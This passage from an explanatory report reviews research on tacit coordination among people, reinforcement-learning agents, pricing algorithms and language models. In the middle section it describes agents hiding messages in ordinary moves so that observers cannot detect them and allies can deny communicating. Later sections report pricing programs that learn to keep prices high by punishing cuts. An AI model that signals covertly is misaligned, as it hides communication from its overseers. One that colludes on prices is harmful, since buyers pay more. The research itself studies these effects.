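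The silent pairs did no better than pairs who never try to signal. García-Gallego and colleagues nevertheless conclude that some of them communicated, because in five pairs in each block the informed player seemed to err on purpose and the partner seemed to respond. These pairs averaged 31.6 wins in the first block and 27.6 in the second, more than pairs who played in other ways. This is weak evidence for a silent code, because one side of the coin came up 32 times in each block, so a pair that happened to stick to that side could have won 32 rounds without communicating.

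Chat helped, though many pairs didn't use their first three minutes of it to agree on signals. In one of the two chat sessions, 19 of 30 pairs played the first block without any signalling, often by agreeing to choose the same number every time. After seeing how the game worked, 21 of the 30 used signals in the second block, and the session's average rose from 29.0 wins to 35.2. In one popular code, both players chose 1 until the informed player switched to 0 to signal a coming run of zeros, and then the other player switched too. Only two of the 30 pairs agreed to signal with deliberate mistakes, the method used in the best theoretical codes. In the other session, the average rose by less than one win between blocks. The best pair overall won 44 rounds.

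### Showing that an action is a signal

In *Signalling Signalhood and the Emergence of Communication* (2009), Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie built a game in which players had no agreed code and first had to show that a movement was a signal. Two players each moved a figure around their own box of four coloured squares. They could see both figures move, but not the colours in the other player's box. They scored if they stopped on the same colour. Since players had to move anyway to reach a square, someone who wanted to signal had to make movements that were clearly not needed to get there.

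Some pairs never developed a way to communicate. Those who did typically began without any signals. They noticed that they often scored on one colour, say red, and began to go there by default. When a player had no red square, they would move oddly, such as by running back and forth. The partner, who expected a direct walk to red, could take this to mean "not red". The pair then used that movement to signal a particular second colour and invented other movements for the remaining colours. The default came first because a player had to know what to expect before an action could look strange. Similarly, when BP skipped a Wednesday price rise in Perth, the change could stand out because BP had raised its prices on so many Wednesdays before.

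People can sometimes coordinate without any special signal. In *Coordination in dynamic interactions by converging on tacitly agreed joint plans*, Le Pargneux, Zeitoun and colleagues (2024) paired adults online for 30 rounds of a game in which each player chose whether to press a button. If exactly one pressed, that player gained about 7 points and the other about 3. If both pressed, they gained nothing, and if neither did, they gained 1 each. Each player had a colour, and both saw the roll of a coloured die before choosing. They could settle on pressing when the die showed their own colour, on the reverse, or on taking turns.

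Le Pargneux and colleagues modelled players who see which plan their partner's choices fit and then play their own part in it. In the first experiment, the model matched 67% of choices, compared with 61.5% for a simple reward-learning model. The advantage is modest, and other models fitted many participants better. Still, ordinary moves may reveal a player's plan when there are only a few obvious plans.

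### Students, small sums and short games

Harrington and colleagues call generalizing from students to managers "a precarious leap". Fonseca and Normann's participants earned £13.71 on average for an hour. In Davis and colleagues' experiment, a signal cost between 2 and 8 cents, since $100 in laboratory money was worth one American dollar. A manager who leads a price increase risks far more, and might signal less often but think harder about how to make the signal work. Few experiments have used managers. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites one by Waichman and colleagues (2014), in which silent pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers.

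Most of these experiments also let people talk without penalizing them for collusion. According to *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, participants who could be penalized for collusion were less likely to discuss price fixing openly, and prices were lower when the talk was less explicit. The gains from free chat may therefore exceed what real firms could get from talking.

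An hour in a laboratory may also be too short for silent coordination to develop. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested this with games of 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly became more collusive, as an earlier study had found. Groups of four never became permanently collusive and produced more on average than competing firms would in theory. Perth's four big chains did learn to raise prices together over about 1,200 daily prices, but BP clearly led their Wednesday increases and the chains may have talked.

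## Trained agents that signal by moving

Software agents can practise together for billions of moves, whereas people in a laboratory tire after an hour or two. Researchers usually train these agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward that depends on the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its reward. When several agents learn at once, the best behaviour for each also depends on what the others have learned so far.

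Signalling that agents develop without a code from their designers is called *emergent communication*. Most researchers who study it give the agents a separate channel for symbols. A training program can then calculate how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's behaviour, and use the receiver's mistakes to correct the sender. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this works only for messages that have no effect on the game. Agents that can signal only through their moves must learn another way. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 29 papers and concluded that such agents often perform worse than agents with a channel, because their moves have to both advance the task and convey information.

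In most of this research, the agents share every reward, as Alice and Bob do in the coin-guessing game. They have no reason to mislead each other, but learning a code is still hard.

### Why a code is hard to learn

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A sender receives one of two equally likely messages and chooses among three moves, worth 4, 3 and 0 points. A receiver sees the move and guesses the message, and a correct guess earns the team a bonus of, say, 10 points. The team does best if the sender makes the 4-point move for one message and the 3-point move for the other. The receiver is then always right, and the team averages 3.5 + 10 = 13.5 points.

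Early in training, though, the sender will probably learn only that the 4-point move scores highest. Once it always makes that move, the receiver learns nothing from watching and can do no better than guess at random. While the receiver ignores the moves, the sender loses a point every time it tries the 3-point one. Neither gains by changing alone, so the team can get stuck at an average of 4 + 5 = 9 points. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*.

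Agents have to experiment to learn, but random moves make their signals harder to read. Suppose an agent has 20 possible moves and makes one of them only in a situation that comes up 1% of the time. A partner who sees that move knows for certain that the situation has come up. If the agent instead explores by picking a random move a fifth of the time, it will also make that move by accident in about 1% of other turns. A partner who sees the move can then be only 45% sure that the situation has come up.

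*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) describes a simple way to keep random exploration from obscuring the signals in agents' moves. During training, each agent makes an exploratory move in the game, and its partners also see the move it currently rates highest. They learn to interpret this second move, which contains no random noise. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two moves are the same and the agents can signal through their moves alone, although they needed the side channel to learn how.

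### Hints with a second meaning

Hu and Foerster tested their method on Hanabi, a card game that has become the standard test for this kind of signalling. The players work together to build five piles, one for each colour, each running from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens and can recover them by discarding. Three wrong plays end the game, and the best possible score is 25.

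A hint is a borderline case of a public action, because it uses up a token but its only purpose is to inform. Its literal content often helps little, since a player who learns that two cards are red may still not know whether to play them. The player can learn more by asking why the partner chose that hint over the other available moves.

Foerster and colleagues built this reasoning into their program, the Bayesian Action Decoder. On each turn, the program first picks a complete rule for the player about to move, such as "hint red if your partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard". Both players know the rule, because they run the same program and share the seed that determines its random choices. The player applies the rule to the cards it can see. The partner sees only the resulting move and eliminates every hand it might hold that would have led to a different move. Under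 the example rule, a discard tells the partner that its newest card is not playable. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes how players using conventions in general also learn from the absence of a signal. Because both players know the rule, the program can explore by trying random rules without making any single move harder to interpret.

In 2018 this was the best two-player Hanabi program anyone had published:

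| Player | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBot, written by hand | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower, written by hand | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| Learned, with basic card counting | 23.62 | 36.5% |
| Learned, with better card counting | 23.92 | 47.5% |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 24.17 | 58.6% |

The agents developed their own conventions. A hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, and the partner played that card next in over 80% of cases. After "white" or "blue", the partner discarded its newest card more than a quarter of the time. Agents sometimes tried to play a card that did not fit, apparently to inform their partner, as Alice does when she guesses wrong on purpose. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the agents got roughly 40% of their information about their own cards from conventions, and the rest from card counting and the literal content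 of hints.

A year later, Hu and Foerster trained agents with less computation and less knowledge of the game, and those agents set new records for learned play in teams of two to five.

### Messages inside an ordinary task

Agents can also hide messages in moves that have nothing to do with communication. Sokota and colleagues first train an agent to do its task well while keeping its choices as random as the task allows. When the agent has a message to send, the message influences each choice it would otherwise have made at random. The method matches messages to moves so that, averaged over all possible messages, every move is exactly as common as before, which keeps the average score the same. A receiver that knows the agent's usual behaviour can infer the message from its moves.

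In one test, the sender had to cross a four-by-four grid from corner to corner in at most eight steps. There are 20 shortest routes and another 296 with a single detour, more than enough to give each of 128 messages its own route. The baseline paired an agent that learned to signal through ordinary reinforcement learning with a receiver that made the best possible guess from each route. With 8 or 32 messages, this pair did about as well as the new method. With 128, its receiver was right only slightly more than half the time, while the new method stayed at or near the optimum.

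The same method worked on much larger messages. An agent balancing a pole on a cart transmitted black-and-white pictures of 256 pixels, and one playing the video game Pong transmitted pictures of 484 pixels. Both transmitted the pictures without errors and lost no points. When the computer replaced 5% of the moves with random ones, the Pong player still won about 80% of its games.

The agent can send a message without losing reward only if its behaviour was already random enough to encode it. If so, an observer who doesn't know the code sees each move as often as usual. Sokota and colleagues suggest that allies could use this to deny having communicated.

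### Signals in a position or a detour

Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, trained three pursuers to catch a faster prey. Every agent could see the positions of all the others, but the pursuers could not send messages. The pursuers earned 50 points for a catch and lost 0.1 for every step without one. Untrained pursuers that are slower than their prey almost never catch it, so they have few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore made the pursuers 20% faster than the prey at first, had them run straight at it, and then slowed them down in stages.

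The trained team could still catch the prey when it moved at half the prey's speed. Three comparison teams all failed at 80% of the prey's speed:

- pursuers that ran straight at the prey and ignored each other
- pursuers with a hand-written strategy for encircling it
- pursuers that had the same staged training but could not see each other

The pursuers in the last team had learned fixed roles. One always came from the left, for example, and another from the right. This worked until the prey became fast enough that the pursuers had to adjust to each other during the chase.

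In Grupen's experiment, all the agents learn together. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the problem easier by fixing the sender's code in advance. Two players take turns moving one token through a maze, but different walls block each player. The seeker plans a route to the treasure and sometimes needs the helper to move the token through a wall that blocks only the seeker. It signals this need by adding a few unnecessary moves before the helper's turn.

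The helper assumes that a seeker with nothing to signal would take the shortest path, so it removes that path from the moves it has seen and treats the rest as a request. People in the box game with coloured squares also recognized a signal by its departure from the direct walk they expected. The helper learned what each detour meant from 100 practice routes, with the seeker answering yes or no to its guesses. Babbling was not a danger because the seeker kept signalling whether or not the helper understood.

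Chen and colleagues tested the pair on 50 combinations of maze and treasure position for each of two maze sizes. Compared with a helper that moved more or less at random, the trained helper raised the success rate by 62% in the smaller mazes and 73% in the larger ones. It came within 4–7% of pairs in which the seeker could tell the helper what to do, although the detours took extra steps. The comparison with direct communication is more impressive, because a random helper is a weak baseline.

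### Testing whether agents signalled

A team can do well without signalling, as the pursuers with fixed roles did at moderate speeds. A move works as a signal only if it depends on something the sender knows and the receiver does not, and the receiver acts differently because of it. Researchers look for both kinds of dependence, then check whether the team does worse when they break the link between what the sender knows and what the receiver does.

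Sokota and colleagues can easily show that the sender's moves carry information, because they draw the message at random and it has no bearing on the task. A receiver that guesses blindly among 128 messages is right less than 1% of the time, so any greater accuracy must come from the sender's moves. This is harder to show for the pursuers studied by Grupen and colleagues, because each pursuer sees the whole field and has private information only about where it will go next. Grupen and colleagues use "implicit signal" for any position that a teammate sees, whether or not the agent chose it to inform anyone. If a signal must be chosen to inform, their results show that pursuers respond to each other but not that they signal.

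Researchers can test whether the receiver responds by counting what it does after each move. The 80% figure for "red" and "yellow" hints in Hanabi is one such count, though it would be more informative alongside the figure for other hints. Grupen and colleagues measured how many bits of information one pursuer's move gives about a teammate's next move. Their team of pursuers reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other teams, and the figure rose as the task got harder.

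Such a measure can mislead when both agents react to the same thing. The pursuers that ignored each other also scored slightly higher at low speeds. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination". It probably arose because the pursuers were all chasing the same prey. Similarly, two petrol stations that both follow the wholesale price will seem to follow each other.

Cutting the link helps to rule this out, but it is harder with moves than with messages, because deleting a move also changes the game itself. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the seeker the same and replacing only the helper. Grupen and colleagues compared their pursuers with a team whose members had never seen each other. This comparison shows that sight is useful, but it doesn't show what the original team would have done if blinded.

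Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, developed a more direct test. The agents must first estimate a list of facts that people can understand, such as a teammate's position, and then choose their moves from those estimates. The experimenter can overwrite one estimate during play without changing the game itself. In a cooking game, overwriting estimates made coordinating teams perform worse, which distinguished them from teams whose members worked independently. Each agent in the coordinating team relied heavily on which way the other was facing.

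### Why trained partners fail with strangers

Agents that trained together often do badly with anyone else. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate this with a game in which two partners choose at the same time and both receive the amount shown:

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
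|---|---|---|---|
| **Player picks A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Player picks B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player picks C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team that trains together will settle on A or on B and earn 2. Researchers call the score of agents that trained together *self-play* and the score of agents from different training runs *cross-play*. About half of all teams will settle on each option, so in cross-play, pairs earn 2 half the time and −2 the other half. Their average is 0, which is less than they would have earned by choosing C.

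Hanabi has the same problem, because its colours are interchangeable. One team may use "red" to mean "play your newest card", while another uses it to mean "discard it". In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed *Other-Play*, a training method that discourages such arbitrary choices by randomly relabelling interchangeable options for each player. With this relabelling, a player in the table who picks A meets a partner who is equally likely to pick A or B, and earns 0 on average, so both learn to pick C. The designers need to know in advance which options are interchangeable, and even then two teams can end up with incompatible habits.

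Forkel and colleagues found that a common training setting, a small bonus for keeping choices random, can have a similar effect without this knowledge. If both players choose nearly at random, neither gains much by favouring A over B, so they don't develop an arbitrary preference. For agents that store a separate set of probabilities for every situation, they proved that a large enough bonus leads to the same behaviour from any starting point. After training, they had the agents make whichever move had become most likely.

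In Hanabi, agents trained in this way did almost as well with agents from other training runs as with their own partners, and beat every earlier specialized method in these pairings. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make agents from all the training runs agree led them to extremely poor play.

Those strangers all came from the same program with different random starting points. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, asked whether agents would still coordinate if different teams had written their code. They varied the technical details of Other-Play to create 22 versions and kept the 11 whose agents played Yokai well with their own partners. Strangers from the same version scored 4.89 on average, and strangers from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for designers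 who want compatible agents, but one group wrote all the versions, based them all on Other-Play, and tested them on a single game.

Human partners have made no such choice, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides test partners that imitate people, based on more than 100,000 human games of Hanabi. It also provides a public set of 3,079 games from which designers can learn human conventions.

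### What strangers can still share

A code that agents develop while training together is likely to be useless with a stranger, but copies of the same agents still share it. Agents may also keep habits they learned with the help of messages. In *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) let simulated vehicles and robots exchange messages during training, then had each act only on what it could observe. They call this "implicit communication", although the agents don't signal through their moves. The students who lost their chat window after using it were in a similar position, and they kept their prices high.

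Agents that trained separately can rely only on what each could work out from the game or learn from a common source. In Hanabi, a player who points out a 1 at the start of the game invites the partner to play it, because every pile begins with a 1. Using red rather than white to mean "play" would be arbitrary, since nothing in the game favors either color. A high price may likewise be easier for a stranger to understand than an arbitrary code, because it resembles what the sender wants the other seller to do. In the spectrum auction, the FCC's market numbers gave bidders a common source.

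Strangers who meet repeatedly can also turn an accidental match into a precedent, as Haller and Crawford's players do. Agents in cross-play tests can rarely do this, because they have finished learning before they meet. They might adapt during a game if their training had taught them to, or if they kept learning while they played.

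## Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

Unlike agents that play Hanabi together, which share a score, two competing pricing programs can each gain by undercutting the other. Such programs have been common for a decade. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of the sellers had automated their prices. Older programs follow fixed rules, but newer ones can learn by trial and error, and economists want to know whether they learn on their own to keep prices high.

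### A table of estimated profits

Much of this research uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program updates the cell for the price it has just charged:

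new estimate = (1 − *w*) × old estimate + *w* × (profit this round + *d* × best estimate in the next situation)

Here *w* is the weight on new evidence and *d* is the discount factor. The last term is the highest number in the row for the situation the program has just entered.

In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues set *w* to 0.15 and *d* to 0.95, in the two-firm market with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Suppose both programs charged 1.82 in the last round. If they stay there, each earns about 0.33 a round, which is worth 0.33 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.60 in total. Say that one program's table has 6.60 for charging 1.82 again and 6.62 for cutting to 1.58, so it cuts. The cut earns 0.37. But in the next situation, where the program has just undercut its rival, the best estimate is only 6.30, because the rival has responded to earlier cuts with cuts of its own.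 The new estimate for cutting is

0.85 × 6.62 + 0.15 × (0.37 + 0.95 × 6.30) = 6.58

This is below 6.60, so the next time both have charged 1.82, the program will charge 1.82 again. It has no built-in information about price wars and accounts for them only because low profits in later rounds feed back into the estimate.

Like other learning agents, the program explores by sometimes picking a price at random. In the main experiment, it picked at random in every round at first, 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and 2% of the time after a million.

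### How high prices went

Each program could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. It remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 225 situations and a table of 3,375 cells. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They ended a session once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Sessions usually lasted between 400,000 and several million rounds.

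They tried 10,000 combinations of *w* and the speed at which random choices died out. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 throughout. They then varied the main experiment:

| Market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One of two sellers has half the other's costs | 0.76 |
| Large random changes in demand | 0.70 |
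| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 0.16 |

The index of 0.16 for impatient programs is close to the competitive level, because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 options and two programs that charged the nearest price above it would score 0.12.

Four students who did not communicate in Fonseca and Normann's experiment captured about 6% of the monopoly profit, far less than four programs did. The students sold identical products, which makes undercutting more tempting, but two programs selling identical products still had an index above 0.77. A bigger difference is that the students played only 29 rounds, far fewer than the programs.

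In Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), two Q-learning programs took turns setting prices instead of setting them at the same time, so each could see the price it was responding to. With only a few prices to choose from, they settled into collusive equilibria. As the number of prices grew, they more often ended up in price cycles like those of petrol retailers, though average prices were still above the competitive level. Ballestero (2021) extended Klein's model to costs that change at random and also found prices above the competitive level.

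In all these markets, each program sees its rival's price. Calvano and his co-authors reported in 2021 that Q-learning programs also learn to collude under imperfect observation, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The programs can therefore collude without perfect evidence of cheating.

### Forcing one price down

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one to undercut the other for a single round. After that, both programs followed the strategies they had learned.

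When one program was forced to cut its price from a shared level of 1.78, its rival cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, in the next round, whatever the size of the forced cut. The first program also charged a low price in that round, although its rival's last price had still been high. Both then raised their prices in steps, and in most sessions they returned to the old level after five to seven rounds. Forced cuts that lasted five rounds led to a similar pattern. A single-round cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

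After a small forced cut, both programs charged even less than the forced price. This is consistent with punishment, but not with prices simply drifting back to their resting point.

However, Calvano and colleagues describe the programs as punishing any move away from the prices they had settled on, not only undercutting. In one session that the researchers mapped in full, prices first fell towards the bottom of the range from every starting point other than the settled prices, even when one program had raised its price. The programs seem to have learned to drop to low prices after any deviation and then climb back up. This makes undercutting unprofitable, but it is cruder than a strategy that responds only to undercutting.

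### Collusion or a failure to learn

High prices can also persist because programs have learned badly. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price a program has charged. If a program tries a price cut in the same round as its rival, the result is poor, and it may avoid cutting for thousands of rounds without discovering that cuts are usually profitable. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin trace seemingly collusive prices to insufficient exploration, and Banchio and Mantegazza trace them to the structure of the learning rule.

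Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the rule so that a program also learns from what its other prices would have earned. After a round in which both sellers charged 1.82, it could calculate that 1.58 would have earned 0.37 instead of 0.33. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports that this faster way of learning led to competitive prices. A real seller can make the calculation only if it knows how demand responds to prices, so the result does not rule out high prices among sellers without this knowledge.

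Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show how much prices depend on which learning programs the sellers use. They paired seven programs, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. One of them, UCB, favours prices it has tried only a few times, because they might turn out to be profitable. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB.

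When UCB played a copy of itself, the price stayed near the top of the allowed range. UCB learns only from its own profits and ignores its rival's prices, so reward and punishment cannot have kept the price high. Each copy could have gained a good deal by undercutting the other. The two copies probably tried the same prices in the same rounds, so neither learned what undercutting would earn.

This explanation fits the Q-learning results less well. Calvano and colleagues generally found the highest collusion indices when programs explored extensively, although more exploration should have lowered prices if too little of it had kept them high. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish anyone, priced almost competitively. In the main experiment, the two programs' final strategies were best responses to each other in about half the sessions, and on average a program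 could have gained only 0.2% by switching to a best response.

This last check is a better test for failure to learn than the forced price cut. Den Boer and colleagues show that strategies without any scheme of reward and punishment can produce the same fall and recovery in prices. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of collusion unless the experimenter also checks that undercutting would be unprofitable and that no other strategy would earn much more. Even then, the programs may be playing an equilibrium that is not collusive. With 15 prices, there are too many possible strategies to sort by hand, because the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits.

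Den Boer and colleagues therefore allowed only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one, which leaves 256 pairs of strategies. They found three equilibria:

- Both programs always charge the low price.
- Both play the grim trigger.
- Both charge the high price if they charged the same price as each other in the last round, and the low price otherwise.

Under the third rule, a program that undercuts gains 0.030 in that round. Both programs charge the low price in the next round, which costs each 0.115, and then return to the high price. This is a small version of the pattern that followed the forced cuts.

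In 1,000 runs, 41% of pairs learned this rule and 2.4% learned the grim trigger. Another 3.6% always charged the low price. The remaining pairs, about 53%, ended with strategies that were not in equilibrium, although their prices could still be high. Calvano and colleagues' claim that such programs "systematically" learn to collude therefore seems too strong, at least for the two-price market. But more than two in five pairs did learn a working system of punishment, despite starting with no knowledge of the market.

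The two-price market also shows why learning takes so long. While a rival's prices are mostly random, a program gains nothing by rewarding or punishing it. In den Boer and colleagues' simulation, the rule that most colluding pairs learned became an equilibrium only after about 12,300 rounds, when random choices had fallen below 29%. By then most programs had learned to charge the low price every time. A pair could discover the value of joint high prices only if both programs picked the high price at random in the same round. The chance of this was 2% at that stage and less than 0.01% by round 40,000. When random choices died out a hundred times faster, only 1% of pairs learned to collude.

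A company would have little reason to wait this long. With a discount factor of 0.95 a round, a dollar earned 200 rounds from now is worth less than a hundredth of a cent today. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter to the firm. It adds that both firms must start the same program at the same time with the same settings and possible prices, and suggests that they would therefore need an explicit agreement. They would not necessarily need one, because two firms could end up with the same settings by buying from the same supplier.

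Companies could also train their programs in a simulation before using them. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of this training would carry over by pairing trained programs with new partners. The index fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20, much as agents in cross-play lose the codes they shared with their old partners. But the programs kept learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original time. Training in advance would shorten the wait, but it would still last thousands of rounds.

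### German petrol stations

Simulations cannot show whether pricing software has raised prices in real markets. The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report price changes to a public database since 2013 and AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations before and after they seemed to have adopted the software.

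No public record shows which stations use the software, so the economists looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them describe the method in a summary, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The economists measured how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, soon after the software reached the market.

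Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. To account for this, the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether a given station would. They reasoned that a brand's head office may help its stations pay for the software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station.

By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but stations without local competitors saw no increase. Better demand prediction should have raised margins at those stations too, so the gain seems to come from weaker competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did.

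Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but their response to price increases did not change. Fast matching discourages price cuts, as it does for the two petrol stations across the street from each other.

In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, and took this as a sign that the programs were learning. The draft identified adopters differently from the final paper, so this timing is less certain than the final results. Simple Q-learning could hardly have learned this fast. A station that changed its price every ten minutes would complete about 53,000 rounds in a year, far fewer than the 400,000 that Calvano and colleagues' fastest programs needed. Software suppliers first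 train their programs on past prices and sales, but publish little about their methods.

The programs may have kept prices high without learning to punish price cuts. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Two neighbours with the same software might arrive at the same high price because the program calculates prices the same way for both, or because it uses data from both. Assad and colleagues could not see which software a station used, so they cannot rule this out. A supplier could also have programmed the software to match price cuts, in which case the stations would punish each other without the software having learned to do so.

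Other field evidence also links pricing algorithms to higher prices but does not establish the cause. *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, calls the evidence that pricing algorithms raise prices "now substantial". Besides the German study, it cites Brown and MacKay, who found that all sellers' prices rise when some adopt faster pricing technology, and Musolff, who found price changes on Amazon that fit tacit collusion. These studies date from 2022 to 2024. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* cites a newer study, from 2026, in which Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner examine how hotels respond to prices recommended by software. People at these hotels can still reject the recommendations, so the study does not test whether programs learn to collude by themselves.

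### Punishing cuts without inviting increases

Of the three routes to coordination, reward and punishment best explains why Q-learning programs that remember past prices and value future profits charge high prices. It also fits the faster matching of price cuts in Germany, whether the programs learned to respond that way or their suppliers programmed them to. Convergence explains the result for the two copies of UCB, which could not have punished each other, and may explain some of the German increase if neighbours used the same software.

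These programs show little sign of signaling through their prices. Two programs in Calvano and colleagues' market have the same record of past prices, so the only private information either could encode is what it will do next. A price increase also doesn't work as an invitation to follow, because the programs tend to respond to it with lower prices. BP's managers in Perth could raise prices at a few stations and wait for competitors to follow, whereas Q-learning programs reach high prices through many thousands of random trials and sustain them by making price cuts unprofitable.

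## Experiments with language-model agents

A Q-learning program starts with no information about its market and needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts with far more information. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text and then to follow instructions, so a shopkeeper can ask it in plain English to set prices. The text probably includes economics textbooks, accounts of price wars, and Schelling's question about meeting in New York. Two sellers who use the same model therefore have a lot in common before either has seen the other's price.

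### Choosing once, without contact

Agents that choose only once, at the same moment, cannot signal to or punish each other, so if they match more often than chance, the reason must be convergence. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 20 models, using questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Players either simply pick an option, guess a partner's pick, or try to pick the same option as the partner.

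The *coordination index* is the chance that two players drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If *m*ⱼ of *n* players chose option *j*, it is

the sum of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) over all options / *n*(*n* − 1)

Suppose 30 of 50 people choose Florida and five choose each of the other four options. The index is (30 × 29 + 4 × 5 × 4) / (50 × 49), or 0.39. Aharon and colleagues multiply the index by the number of options. Here, that gives 1.94, which means the players match almost twice as often as they would by choosing at random. With five options, the highest possible score is 5.

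Seven models, whose answers the researchers pooled, clearly beat people at picking. They also held their own in Amsterdam when they had to guess or coordinate, but fell well behind people in Nottingham. Groups of models from one family did better than the pooled group:

| | People | Llama models (Meta) | Qwen models (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, picking | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinating | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
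| Nottingham, picking | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinating | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

By these averages, the Llama models do better than people at coordinating in Nottingham, although Aharon and colleagues write that people still beat one-family groups there. The models clearly lead at picking, but this is little evidence of skill, because people who are only picking choose what they like, and their tastes differ more than the models' habits do.

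The models often missed the options that people coordinated on. Most people who tried to coordinate on a place chose Florida. The models tended to choose the first option listed, which didn't help them coordinate because the researchers shuffled the list. When choosing a prize, people coordinated on money and scored 4.33. The models leaned towards chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored without being asked to coordinate. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

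Aharon and colleagues found that two OpenAI models scored no better, and sometimes worse, when they reasoned longer before answering. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year the local football club won the league. A focal point has to be obvious, because a partner may not find the same clever reason for choosing an option. Still, the Nottingham instruction improved the models' scores overall, and they matched or exceeded people's.

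Models from the same family match more often because they share habits. Suppose one model chooses A 80% of the time and B otherwise, and another model does the reverse. Two copies of either model match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a mixed pair matches with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If players choose independently, a mixed pair cannot match more often than the average of the two same-model pairs. Mixing models with people has a similar effect. In the Nottingham coordination task, the score was 0.87 lower when half the players were people and half were copies of one OpenAI model than when all were people.

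Language models can also find a focal point when their interests conflict. In another game, two players each assign numbered discs on a board to themselves or the other player. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. One OpenAI model, paired with students' recorded choices, reached a combined score of about 61, compared with 51 for two students. It played much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearer player.

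### Two sellers and a few words of instruction

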